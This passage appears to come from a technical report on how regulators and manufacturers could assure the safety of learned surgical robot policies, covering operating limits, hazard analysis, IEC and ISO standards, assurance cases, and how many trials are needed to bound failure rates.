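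The FDA is considering a two-stage approach to evidence, modelled on how doctors train and qualify. The first stage is benchmarking, which needs no patients. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) lists clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and generalisability among the things to assess, with further competencies for systems that plan and execute several steps by themselves. The second stage is clinical confirmation under real or representative conditions, which need not be a full trial. Mondaq describes options ranging from the use of old patient data, through "shadow deployment", in which the system runs alongside normal care without affecting it, to a prospective or randomised study.

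Passing a set of competency tests supports a weaker conclusion about a neural network than about a surgical trainee. Both progress from models to animals to closely watched steps in real operations, and neither is tested on every variation in anatomy. But an examiner can assume that a trainee who handles ten awkward cases has understood something that will help with the eleventh. The adversarial failures that Jin and colleagues found make that assumption unsafe for a neural network.

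Shadow deployment has a narrower use in surgery than in radiology. The policy could run during real operations and propose motions that nobody executes, which would safely show how it responds to human anatomy, blood and smoke. But the images would still depend on the surgeon's motions, so a shadow run, like recorded video, would not show what happens after the policy's own motions. A company could use shadow deployment to rule out a bad policy before a trial.

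The paper also raises the idea of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. According to Mintz, the monitoring might consist of repeated benchmarks, clinicians' review of samples and checks for declining performance. This makes some sense for software that drafts reports, because a radiologist can catch a bad draft. It is poorly suited to surgical cutting, because the patient would already have been injured by the time clinicians reviewed a sample, and a rare fault might take hundreds of operations to appear.

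Another difficulty is that companies building on someone else's model may not know what it was trained on. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a voluntary master file for foundation models, the large pretrained models that others adapt. The model's developer would give the FDA confidential information, which reviewers could consult when assessing a device based on the model. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device's manufacturer would still have to prove safety and effectiveness. If a company turned a model such as NVIDIA's into a surgical product, a master file could spare it from obtaining trade secrets about the pretraining, but would not shorten the animal work.

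Quick agreement is unlikely. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the agency intends to keep its risk-based approach. It quotes Rick Abramson, director of the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence, as saying that the goal is formal guidance, some broad and some on particular topics.

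The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons argues in a white paper (SAGES (2025)) that the rules were developed around devices with fixed functions, and that regulators often rely on technical benchmarks that may not reflect patients' outcomes. The objection applies to all three documents. A company could follow them carefully, document latency, data and benchmarks in detail, and still be unable to say how often its robot would injure someone.

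### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has no equivalent of the 510(k). Under its Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer shows that the device meets a list of general safety and performance requirements and affixes the CE mark. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body has to check this first. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, designated by national authorities. Devices are classed by risk as I, IIa, IIb or III, and higher classes receive closer scrutiny.

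Teleoperated surgical robots have generally gone into class IIb, as active devices that treat patients in a potentially hazardous way. A learned policy might move a robot into class III under Rule 22 of the regulation, which covers active therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient, and gives closed-loop systems as an example. A robot that identifies a duct and then clips it arguably fits this description, though a manufacturer could reply that finding a duct is navigation, not diagnosis. Class III devices normally require a clinical investigation. The EU's AI Act adds further duties.

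In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees devices under 2002 regulations based on older EU law. Approved bodies do the work that notified bodies do in the EU, and the mark is called UKCA. The agency accepts many CE-marked devices under transitional arrangements, so a manufacturer that has completed the EU process can often sell in Britain without repeating it. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

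## Defining the use, the hazards and the safety argument

On any of these routes, a manufacturer has to state exactly what its robot will do, work out how that could injure a patient, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Standards cover all three tasks, but most were written for conventional machines and software.

Suppose a company wants to sell a learned policy that helps close a cut in the small bowel. The surgeon marks where each stitch should go, the robot drives the needle through both edges, and the surgeon ties the knot.

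### Operating limits for one task

Operating limits state the tasks, tissues, equipment and conditions in which a surgeon may use the policy. For the bowel example they might read as follows, though the numbers here are invented and real ones would have to come from tests:

- Task: one stitch at a time through a straight cut no longer than 3 cm, which the surgeon has already exposed and marked.
- Tissue: small bowel that looks healthy, with no swelling, radiation damage or scarring from earlier operations.
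- Instruments: two specified needle drivers within their rated number of uses, one size of needle and one type of thread.
- Camera: one model of endoscope, 6 to 10 cm from the cut, with a clean lens, held still during each stitch.
- Lighting: the endoscope's own lamp at a fixed setting, with no visible smoke and no blood over the marks.
- Patients: adults having planned surgery, excluding emergencies and pregnancy.
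- Supervisor: a surgeon trained on this function, at a console in the operating room, watching the image with both hands on the controllers and doing nothing else.
- End of automatic control: the surgeon moves a controller or presses a pedal, the software loses sight of the needle or a mark, the video freezes, the pull on the tissue exceeds a set force, or the patient moves.

Instrument use is limited because the ACT policy in the Open-H-Embodiment study performed worse as its instruments wore. The patient group also needs to be defined carefully. FDA's 2023 guidance for devices such as automated ventilators, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, recommends that manufacturers identify where the automated method departs from ordinary care, for instance by using one measurement where clinicians would assess the whole patient. The policy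 has only the image and the joint readings, whereas a surgeon closing a bowel also knows the patient's history and can judge how fragile the tissue is.

Someone must also be able to check each limit. "Looks healthy" relies on the surgeon's judgement, which is probably fine. "No visible smoke" is weaker, because smoke too thin for the surgeon to notice might still affect the network. A measured limit on image contrast would be better.

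Automatic control is hard to end safely in the middle of a stitch. The same guidance uses the term "fallback mode" for the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating, and advises manufacturers to allow for the user's reaction time. The robot can hold still if the needle is in free space, but if the needle is halfway through the bowel, holding still could tear the wall when the patient breathes, and letting go would leave a loose needle. The surgeon's hand controllers may also be out of alignment with the instruments, so the software would have to realign them before the surgeon could take control.

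Narrow limits reduce the evidence a company needs, but they also reduce the number of patients who can benefit, and surgeons are tempted to exceed them. A surgeon who has used the function on fifty healthy bowels will probably try it on a slightly swollen one.

### From hazard to residual risk

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The manufacturer starts with the intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as use on a swollen bowel.

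It then lists the hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. A needle moving under power is a hazard even when everything works. A hazardous situation exposes somebody to the hazard, such as when the needle is heading too deep. The harm is the resulting injury, in this case a stitch that catches the back wall of the bowel as well as the front, which can block the bowel.

Next, the manufacturer estimates severity and probability for each sequence of events. It can split the probability in two:

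$$P_{\text{harm}} = P_1 \times P_2$$

$P_1$ is the chance that the hazardous situation arises, and $P_2$ is the chance that it then leads to harm. If the needle heads too deep in 1 stitch out of 1,000, and the surgeon fails to stop it in 1 of 5 such cases, the estimated chance of harm is 1 in 5,000 per stitch. At ten stitches per patient, that is about 1 patient in 500.

The manufacturer compares the estimated risk with criteria it has already set. If the risk is too high, it adds controls, first by changing the design, then by adding protection, and last by relying on warnings and training. For example, it might choose a needle too small to reach the back wall before it considers an alarm. It also checks that each control works and creates no new hazard, since a monitor that often stops the robot will often leave a needle in tissue. The manufacturer weighs the residual risk against the benefits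 and keeps checking it after the device is on sale.

A companion document applies this process to machine learning. In the final draft, ISO (2026) advises manufacturers to set the acceptance criteria for a model before development, because test results could otherwise influence the criteria. It also distinguishes these criteria from those for acceptable risk. A policy could meet a target of 95% successful stitches and still be too dangerous if the other 5% perforate the bowel. According to BSI's *Medical devices. Guidance on the application of ISO 14971*, the companion document also covers autonomy, cybersecurity and declines in a model's performance over time.

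The published version, ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), appeared in June. The draft excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, which could exclude those that use vision-language-action models or Diffusion Policy. ACT is a borderline case because its training uses a generative technique. ISO 14971 still applies to devices that use any of these methods, so their manufacturers would have the same duties with less guidance.

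### The same injury from different causes

A hazard table for the suturing task might include these rows:

| Cause | What happens first | Wrong motion | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Smoke blurs the edge of the cut | Needle goes too deep | Stitch catches the back wall and blocks the bowel |
| Natural | A reflection on wet tissue resembles the needle | Gripper closes on the bowel | Crushed wall, which may leak later |
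| Model error | The image is clear, but the bowel wall is thinner than any in the training data | Needle goes too deep | Stitch catches the back wall and blocks the bowel |
| Model error | The image is clear, but small errors have left the gripper in an unfamiliar position | Gripper pulls back with the needle in tissue | Torn wall, leak and infection |
| Deliberate attack | Someone alters the video too slightly for the surgeon to notice | Gripper pulls back with the needle in tissue | Torn wall, leak and infection |
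| Deliberate attack | Someone adds a change that resembles a shift in lighting | Needle goes too deep | Stitch catches the back wall and blocks the bowel |

Smoke, unusual anatomy and an attacker can all lead to a blocked bowel. The harm is equally severe in each case, but $P_2$ may differ. A surgeon who sees smoke is prepared for a problem, but gets no warning before the gripper moves if an altered image looks normal.

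The table also helps manufacturers choose controls. Better smoke extraction and a secure video link each address a single cause, smoke or an attacker, but a limit on pulling force could reduce tearing whatever caused the motion. A manufacturer with a limited budget might therefore start with controls that act close to the injury, such as a force limit, even though research papers tend to concentrate on the image.

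*Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a white paper by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues for the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that surgical AI guides irreversible actions and leaves no time to cross-check a wrong recommendation. It puts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems in the highest of three risk tiers. The argument is strong for cutting a bile duct but weaker for a single stitch, which the surgeon can remove and redo if anyone notices the mistake. A stitch through the back wall may go unnoticed until the patient falls ill days later, so the manufacturer should also record how likely the surgeon is to spot each error.

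The table leaves out hazards that start with the user, such as a surgeon who looks away because the last thirty stitches went well. FDA warns that manufacturers cannot always predict such errors until people use the device in realistic conditions, and recommends recording how users respond to faults during clinical studies. New hazards can also emerge during deployment. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had to revisit their hazard analysis because the system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a problem nobody had listed during design.

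### Why the probabilities are hard to estimate

For a motor, a manufacturer can estimate the failure rate from wear data. A trained network doesn't wear out. Given the same input, most policies produce the same output every time, and those that start from random numbers, like Diffusion Policy, still follow a pattern fixed by training. Whether an error occurs depends mainly on which situations the policy meets:

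$$P_{\text{error}} = \sum_x p(x)\,e(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs in practice, and $e(x)$ is the chance that the policy errs in it. Training determines $e$ but not $p$, which depends on the hospital and its patients. The same network could therefore have a different error rate in a hospital with older lamps or sicker patients.

Errors also cluster. One patient with a thin bowel wall might receive ten bad stitches, so a trial of 1,000 stitches in 20 animals provides less information than 1,000 independent tests would. The team has to account for this when choosing the size of later trials.

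Under IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical software, manufacturers assume a 100% probability of software failure instead of estimating it. They then classify the software by the injury that failure could cause, taking into account safeguards outside the software. Class A covers software that cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk, Class B covers possible minor injury, and Class C covers possible serious injury or death. A higher class requires more thorough development and documentation.

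Our suturing policy would be in Class C unless an independent safeguard ruled out serious injury. The 100% probability applies only to the software failing. For an injury to occur, the needle must also be in a dangerous place and the surgeon must miss the error.

NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a planned second edition that would replace the three classes with two levels, merging Classes B and C into Level II. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) notes that manufacturers cannot yet claim to conform to the new edition because it is still a draft. Training slides from Qualio, a software vendor, indicate that the lower level would be limited to software that could cause only negligible harm or is very unlikely to contribute to harm, and that hardware safeguards would still count toward the classification. A suturing policy would almost certainly be in Level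 II, so these changes would not help its manufacturer.

The larger problem is that IEC 62304 was written for software that fails to meet its specification. When a policy misjudges a thin bowel wall, the code has run as written, so there is no faulty line to correct. Paterson and colleagues argue that established software assurance methods don't work for machine learning, because training data take the place of a detailed specification. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for functions that work as built but aren't good enough for the situation.

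The 100% assumption also treats a policy that errs once in 100 stitches the same as one that errs once in 100,000. It is sensible for deciding how carefully to develop the software, but a manufacturer needs measured error rates to judge the residual risk.

### Exploitability in place of probability

Estimating the probability of an attack is even harder. Nobody is known to have attacked a learned policy during an operation, so past frequency would suggest a risk of zero, but a single disgruntled employee or published tool could suddenly raise the risk. An attacker can also time the attack for the most dangerous point in the operation.

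Under security standards for medical devices and the FDA's cybersecurity guidance, assessors rate exploitability, meaning how easily someone could carry out an attack. They consider whether the attacker has to be in the room or can work over a network, what skill and access the attack requires, whether a user has to be tricked into helping, and whether working attack code is already public. They then consider this rating alongside the severity of the harm.

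In the suturing example, the difficulty of an attack depends largely on how the video reaches the computer. If it travels through a short cable inside a locked cart, an attacker has to open the cart. The same policy is easier to attack if the company sends the video to a server elsewhere in the hospital. A laboratory test that directly alters the images measures what could happen after an attacker gained access, but not how hard it would be to gain access.

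The attack still belongs in the main risk file. ISO 14971 covers security risks, and FDA's closed-loop guidance lists cybersecurity threats among the hazards that arise from a device. But a manufacturer shouldn't convert "low exploitability" into a number such as 1 in 10,000 and multiply it by $P_2$. That number would look comparable with the rate for smoke, but no data would support it.

### What the electrical and robot standards add

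IEC 60601-1 is the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, covering hazards such as electric shock, heat and moving parts. It requires equipment to stay safe when a single fault occurs. The manufacturer must also identify the device's essential performance, meaning any clinical function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. For the suturing robot, this would probably include stopping when the surgeon presses the pedal.

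A learned control policy can make a wrong motion without anything having broken, so the error arguably belongs to normal operation. If so, under the single-fault rule the robot should stay safe even when a policy error coincides with a fault, such as a failed brake.

IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment, including some that address the danger of unintended movement. These requirements and the position control tests in the FDA's draft guidance on surgical robots cover the arm but not how the network selects a motion.

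IEC TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report, so it offers guidance on autonomy but sets no requirements. It describes a device's autonomy by who monitors the situation, generates the options, selects one and carries it out. In our example, the surgeon selects the entry point and monitors the robot, and the robot executes the stitch. However, the policy also selects the needle's path within each stitch, and the surgeon sees that choice only as it happens. This description is more useful than "Level 2" because it identifies the decisions that the company has to test.

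### Building the argument

The risk file for even this small product could run to thousands of pages. An assurance case is a written argument that links a safety claim to its evidence so that a reviewer can follow the reasoning. The FDA already asks infusion pump makers for one. Paterson and colleagues, who call it a safety case, stress that its claims hold only in a stated operating context. For our product, the operating limits define that context.

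The AMLAS method builds a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages. Its worked example is a car that has to recognise stop signs. The developer starts with the hazard, a missed sign, and derives a safety requirement that the detector must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. In the next stage, the developer turns this requirement into a testable target, an average precision of at least 0.90 that must also hold across stated amounts of rain, fog and glare.

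The developer must then show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and record the decisions made during training. The model is next verified on data that the development team has not used. In the last stage, the developer checks the model on the actual hardware and sets up monitoring for when it is in use.

The requirements for suturing would be harder to write. A car's camera records many frames of the same sign, so the car can safely miss the sign in some of them, but a single wrong motion during suturing may tear the bowel. The company could require the needle to enter within 1 mm of the surgeon's mark and never go deeper than 3 mm, then test this under specified amounts of smoke, blood and glare.

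AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning for perception and prediction. A policy trained by imitation also uses supervised learning, so the AMLAS stages on data and training apply fairly well. Verification on stored images applies less well, because the policy runs in a closed loop.

*AMLAS-RL*, presented in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), adapts the method to policies that learn by trial and error. Its only example so far is a delivery vehicle, and a demonstration on a physical robot is still planned. The closest medical example that Paterson and colleagues cite is the AI Clinician, which recommends, but does not give, doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. Its assessors found it hardest to define the scope and the safety requirements, because the illness and the setting are so uncertain.

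A small claim tree for the suturing task could look like this:

- Top claim: within its operating limits, the suturing function adds no unacceptable risk of injury.
  - The policy rarely makes a dangerous motion.
    - In normal conditions: trials on phantoms, ex vivo tissue and live animals, run by people who did not train the policy.
    - In the worst smoke, blood and glare that the limits allow: trials with measured amounts of each.
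  - A dangerous motion rarely causes injury.
    - The surgeon stops it in time: timed tests with errors that the surgeon doesn't expect.
    - The robot stops what the surgeon misses: tests that feed bad commands to its motion limits and monitors.
  - An attacker cannot easily alter the video or cause serious injury by doing so.
    - Access is difficult: security tests of the whole path from camera to computer.
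    - The damage is limited: adversarial tests on the complete robot.
  - The hospital's robot and its use match the tests.
    - Surgeons stay within the limits: usability tests that include borderline patients.
    - The installed system behaves as tested: integration tests and logs from real operations.

The claims about dangerous motions and injuries correspond to $P_1$ and $P_2$. The argument needs a separate branch for attacks because robustness in AMLAS concerns variation the developer expects in operation. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this in the stop-sign example with a detector that meets its target until the fog level $\epsilon$ passes 0.5. That $\epsilon$ measures fog, so the result does not show that the detector would withstand an attacker who alters the image by a similar amount.

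Drawing the tree can also expose dependence between branches. If thick smoke confuses the policy, it may also obscure the view of the surgeon and of any monitor that relies on the same camera. $P_2$ then has to come from tests in smoke, because a figure measured in clear conditions would understate the risk.

### Can the argument be written to fit the conclusion?

Critics of assurance cases point out that the manufacturer knows the conclusion before it starts writing. Because it wants to sell the robot, it will tend to look for evidence that the robot is safe and explain away evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued this at length and sees confirmation bias as the central danger.

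In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A robot maker could make a similar mistake by treating twenty years of successful teleoperation as evidence that a learned policy is safe, when that policy has never been used on a patient.

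One reply is that the alternatives have the same weakness. A company without an assurance case still selects its tests and believes in its product, and the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning from the test reports. Haddon-Cave himself wanted safety cases to be shorter and focused on risk, not abolished.

Defenders can also point to rules that limit the author's freedom. The ISO draft's advice to set acceptance criteria in advance makes it harder to loosen them after a bad result. AMLAS requires verification to be independent of development, and its standard argument patterns make a missing branch easier to spot. But Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that patterns may also lead a company to reuse an argument where it doesn't hold.

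These replies are convincing only if someone other than the author tries to find where the argument fails. For the suturing robot, the company could pay an outside team to look for patients, images and attacks that fall within the operating limits but lead to a torn bowel. The company could then report every such case in the file, since a regulator could reasonably be suspicious of a file that contained none.

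## Measuring performance under normal conditions

The claim tree for the suturing robot needs evidence that the policy rarely makes a dangerous motion when the image is clear and the anatomy is ordinary. Developers usually gather this evidence first in simulation, then on phantoms, removed organs, live animals and a few patients, and finally in a full clinical trial. Each attempt costs more as the tests become more realistic, so the most realistic stages tend to have the fewest attempts.

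### Simulation

A simulator can run a policy in closed loop as often as the computing budget allows. *SUFIA-BC* (Moghani, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) trained four policies on 50 demonstrations for each of five surgical tasks in a simulated da Vinci Research Kit, then ran each policy 50 times on each task. These 1,000 runs would take weeks on a real robot. Success rates ranged from 14% for an ACT policy with one camera at passing a needle between two arms to 100% for ACT with extra cameras at pulling tissue aside. The extra cameras tripled ACT's success rate at passing the needle but cut its success rate at moving a training block from 78% to 46%.

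However, the simulator also gave some of these policies information that a real robot wouldn't have. Two of the four used 3D points instead of colour images, and the simulator selected the relevant points using exact labels for which pixels belonged to which object. A real system would have to estimate those labels, sometimes with blood obscuring the view.

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, used simulation to choose among 31 designs for a policy that removes a rabbit's appendix. They reconstructed the organs from depth recordings of a cadaver and tested each design in 16 episodes of 15 seconds. An episode ended as a serious failure if the instrument strained more than 10 mm from its entry point in the body wall. They also required progress on the task, because a policy that does nothing never fails this way.

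The study's most useful finding is that a policy's error on recorded demonstrations can fall while serious failures in closed loop become more frequent. As the researchers let more layers of a pretrained image network change during training, the error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but serious failures rose from 6% to 69%. A company that selected its policy by error on recorded data could therefore have picked the most dangerous one.

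Sixteen episodes is a small number for a simulator. The winning design had 3 serious failures and a more cautious design had 1, but that difference could easily be chance. All 31 designs together used about two hours of simulated time, so running more episodes was probably feasible. The best score out of 31 also tends to be partly luck, so a developer should run the winning design again on fresh episodes before reporting its success rate.

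### How a simulation earns credibility

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 2018 standard, V&V 40, and the FDA's 2023 guidance on computer models in device submissions both base the amount of checking a model needs on the decision that depends on it.

A company first states the question it wants to answer. For the suturing robot, this might be whether the needle stays less than 3 mm deep in bowel walls of different thickness. The company then defines the context of use, meaning what the simulation will contribute to the answer. It might use the simulation only to help choose which thicknesses to test on real tissue, or it might use it to replace some of those tests.

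Next the company rates the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. A simulation used only to suggest bench tests has little influence, so rough agreement with reality may be enough. One that replaces animal tests of needle depth strongly influences a decision that could injure someone, so the company must check it much more thoroughly.

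In verification, the company checks whether the software solves its equations correctly. In validation, it compares the software's predictions with physical measurements, including the uncertainty in both. It must also show that the validation tests are relevant to the intended use, because a model that correctly predicts how healthy bowel stretches may be wrong about swollen bowel.

Yee and colleagues' simulator would be adequate for a low-risk use but not a high-risk one. They gave the organs typical soft-tissue stiffness values instead of fitting them to the specimen. The winning design had no serious failures in 15 sessions on a real robot with a rabbit cadaver, and the instrument never strayed more than 0.23 mm from its entry point. The simulator had produced serious failures in 3 of 16 episodes. It erred on the safe side and may still have ranked the designs correctly, but nobody could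 use it to state a failure rate.

Some developers now train a neural network to act as the simulator. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes one that generates video of what happens after a robot's actions. For six general-purpose robot policies, the success rates it predicted correlated strongly with the real ones ($r = 0.983$) over 90 matched sessions per policy. None of the tasks were surgical. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate rates, because predictions that were all half the true value would give $r = 1$. The FDA's 2023 guidance covers models built on physics or other first principles, not standalone machine-learning models, so a company that used a learned simulator would have to agree on a method with the agency.

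### Phantoms and removed organs

Tests on a phantom use the real camera, arm and instruments, and a team can repeat the same task many times. They are therefore good at exposing mechanical slack, delays and wear, but much less reliable for predicting how a policy will behave on tissue.

*SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained an ACT policy to pick up a needle using 500 demonstrations on a suture pad. The policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on the pad but only 1 of 20 on pig liver and gallbladder. With twice as many pad demonstrations, it succeeded in 19 trials on the pad and none on the pig organs. Policies trained only on phantoms often went to the wrong place or misjudged depth, and in a separate cutting task they sometimes approached the wrong tube. Adding 500 clips of surgical video to the training data raised the needle policy's success on the pig organs to 10 of 20 trials.

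Lin and colleagues saw no such drop with their grasping policy, which did equally well on phantoms and a pig's stomach. One likely reason is that software first converts the camera view into a small image built from depth and object outlines, and the policy uses only that image, in which silicone and stomach look more alike. How well phantom results predict performance on tissue therefore depends on the policy, and a manufacturer would have to demonstrate the link for its own policy.

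Ex vivo organs add natural texture and variation. Chen and colleagues included gallbladders with the duct and artery in swapped positions or with incompletely dissected tubes. The best policies cut the right tissue in 10 of 20 such trials. This is useful evidence about performance near the operating limits, and it costs far less than an animal study. But a removed organ doesn't bleed, breathe or heal, so these trials can't test whether a clip holds or a crushed bowel leaks three days later.

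### Live animals

After the cadaver tests, Yee and colleagues ran their appendix policy on four live rabbits in one day, with the current on so the robot could cut and seal tissue. A surgeon supervised and could take over at any moment. The policy completed three of the four operations, each in a single run from the first approach to the cut. In the fourth, a safeguard on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy had done anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later with no gross abnormality.

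The team attributes the fourth case to the arm's controller, not the policy. That is fair in a research paper, but a manufacturer sells the whole robot, so it would have to count this case.

This experiment showed that the policy could work in tissue that bleeds and moves with breathing, and that the animals recovered, neither of which a bench test could show. But the policy controlled the instruments for only about 66 seconds in total across the three completed operations. The rabbits were also presumably healthy, and their abdomens differ from those of humans.

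The system's second network, which was meant to recognise the stage of the operation from the video, failed in the live rabbits. It agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon supplied the stage by pressing a key. The problem was already clear in earlier tests on the cadaver, where the network typically jumped to the final stage within about 10 seconds.

The team trained the policy for live animals from scratch, on 849 new demonstrations from four other rabbits, so the cadaver results come from a network with different weights. Those results support the choice of design, but a company that wanted to cite both sets of results to a regulator for one product would have to repeat the cadaver tests with the final network.

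### The first patients and the pivotal trial

An early feasibility study in the United States normally involves fewer than ten patients at first, and the FDA allows it while the design may still change. It can show whether human anatomy, the camera view and operating room routine match the developers' assumptions, and whether surgeons can hand over control and take it back. It provides very little evidence about safety rates, because ten patients without an injury are compatible with a true injury rate as high as 26%. If the team retrains the network after the fifth of ten patients, it has tested two policies on five patients each.

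A pivotal trial is the main clinical evidence for a marketing decision. The company fixes the version of the policy, the outcomes and the number of patients beforehand, and usually compares the results with those of surgeons working without the function. Such a trial can detect complications that take weeks to appear, and it includes the range of patients that the entry criteria allow. Rare injuries are hard to measure even in a large trial, because few are likely to occur among the patients enrolled.

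### How many successes are enough

Kim and colleagues report eight successes on eight gallbladders. If the true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, known as the one-sided 95% lower bound:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 8$ the bound is 0.69. A policy that fails on nearly a third of gallbladders would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing this test. The bound applies only to organs selected and prepared like those tested.

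Many robotics papers rely on trial counts this small. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists confidence intervals for ten trials, calculated with the Wilson method, a common two-sided formula. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 24% to 76%, and ten in ten with 72% or higher. The Open-H-Embodiment team tried each suturing subtask ten times on pork belly, so even a perfect score on a subtask is compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

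A safety claim usually concerns failures. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $q$, a company needs enough failure-free trials that $(1-q)^n$ falls to 5% or less. If it allows for one failure, the number rises by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

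A rough shortcut for the middle column is to divide 3 by the failure rate.

Surgeons injure the bile duct in about 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. To show that a robot does no worse, a company would need almost 1,000 operations without one such injury. Few device trials are that large, so the evidence on rare injuries will usually have to combine patient data with animal and bench tests. Bench tests can supply the large number of trials needed, provided the company can show that the tests resemble surgery closely enough.

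### Many steps on a few organs

Counting tasks instead of operations gives a larger sample but no more precision about whether a whole operation will succeed. The gallbladder phase has 17 tasks, so eight organs give 136. If all 136 count as independent successes, the lower bound is 97.8% per task, compared with 69% per operation. But the patient needs all 17 tasks to go right, and $0.978^{17}$ is about 0.69.

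Compounding also means that the robot needs a very high success rate on each task. In the earlier example, 99% success per task gave only about 84% for the whole phase. To complete the phase 99% of the time without second attempts, the robot would need to succeed at each task 99.94% of the time. A policy that can recover from a missed grasp will complete the phase more often than its per-task success rate implies, which is a good reason to report results for the complete procedure as well as for each task.

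The larger problem is that errors cluster within an animal. Besides the tissue itself, its stitches share the lighting and camera position, and an early bad stitch can distort the tissue for the next. Statisticians correct for this by working out an effective number of trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of stitches per animal, and the correlation $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within an animal, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

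If none of the 1,000 stitches in the earlier 20-animal example failed, and $\rho$ is 0, the company can claim a failure rate below 0.3%. With a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the 1,000 stitches provide only as much information as about 170 independent stitches, and the upper limit rises to 1.8%. With $\rho$ at 1, they provide as much as 20, and the limit rises to 14%. The company can't estimate $\rho$ from a trial without failures, because there are no failures to cluster, so it has to use earlier tests in which some stitches failed.

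*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for industrial robots, has the same problem because each job starts from the state the last job left. It recommends either treating a whole run as the unit of analysis or accounting for the dependence between jobs, and warns that the usual corrections can be unreliable when there are few runs. For surgery, the cautious equivalent is to treat each organ or animal as the unit of analysis.

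### Comparing policies fairly

Robotics researchers have become stricter about how they run trials in the past two years, but many still do not use the better methods. *Mulligan* (2026) shows why these methods matter by citing a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in 0 of 8 from identical starting positions after an unrelated change to the laboratory. If a team had tested its old policy before that change and its new one after it, the comparison would not have shown which policy was better.

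*Mulligan* compares policies by alternating them within one session, from the same starting positions, and keeping the record of which policy ran in each trial sealed until the end. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) similarly runs every policy in random order from each starting position, and the operator doesn't know which one is moving the robot. This prevents the operator from unconsciously favouring one policy, for example by placing the object a little more conveniently for it.

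A fixed grid of starting positions covers the workspace evenly and makes comparisons easy, but it doesn't account for how often each position would occur in surgery. For the statistical bounds above, the team should draw positions at random from a range that reflects real use.

Researchers also want to stop testing early when the answer is obvious. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) explains that an ordinary statistical test doesn't allow this, because the evaluator has to fix the number of trials in advance and may run the test only once. Adding ten more trials because the result was nearly significant raises the risk of a false positive. With five looks at the data, that risk grows from the usual 5% to about 14%. The paper proposes a sequential test, STEP, that allows a check after every trial and sets a stricter threshold to compensate. *Beyond Binary Success*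 (2026) extends this approach to partial scores, which carry more information per trial than pass or fail.

These methods show which policy is better, but a regulator wants to know whether the chosen policy is safe enough. A policy can clearly outperform a poor alternative and still not be safe enough.

In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues in Dresden (2026) trained a robot to assist a surgeon by holding the bowel. The surgeon points at a piece of bowel with an instrument, and the robot grasps it, waits for the surgeon to take hold of the other end, and pulls it taut. They trained the policy, an ACT network with a separate output section for each phase of the task, on 120 demonstrations on a phantom.

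The new policy was tested from 20 preset combinations of starting position and grasping point. Two medical students and a surgical resident, all blinded, judged the final image of each run, and a majority vote determined success. The new policy succeeded in 17 of 20 runs and ordinary ACT in 10, a difference just within the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.041$). Two vision-language-action models succeeded in none. Without further training, the new policy succeeded in 12 of 15 runs on ex vivo pig bowel.

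The study design is better than most in the field, but the one-sided lower confidence bounds on the success rate are 66% on the phantom and 56% on pig bowel. When the team changed the lighting, camera angle, target or visible fat, the new policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and ACT in 6, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Five runs per change are too few to tell which change hurt performance. The team reports only examples from live pigs, and acknowledges that poor depth perception caused some failed grasps.

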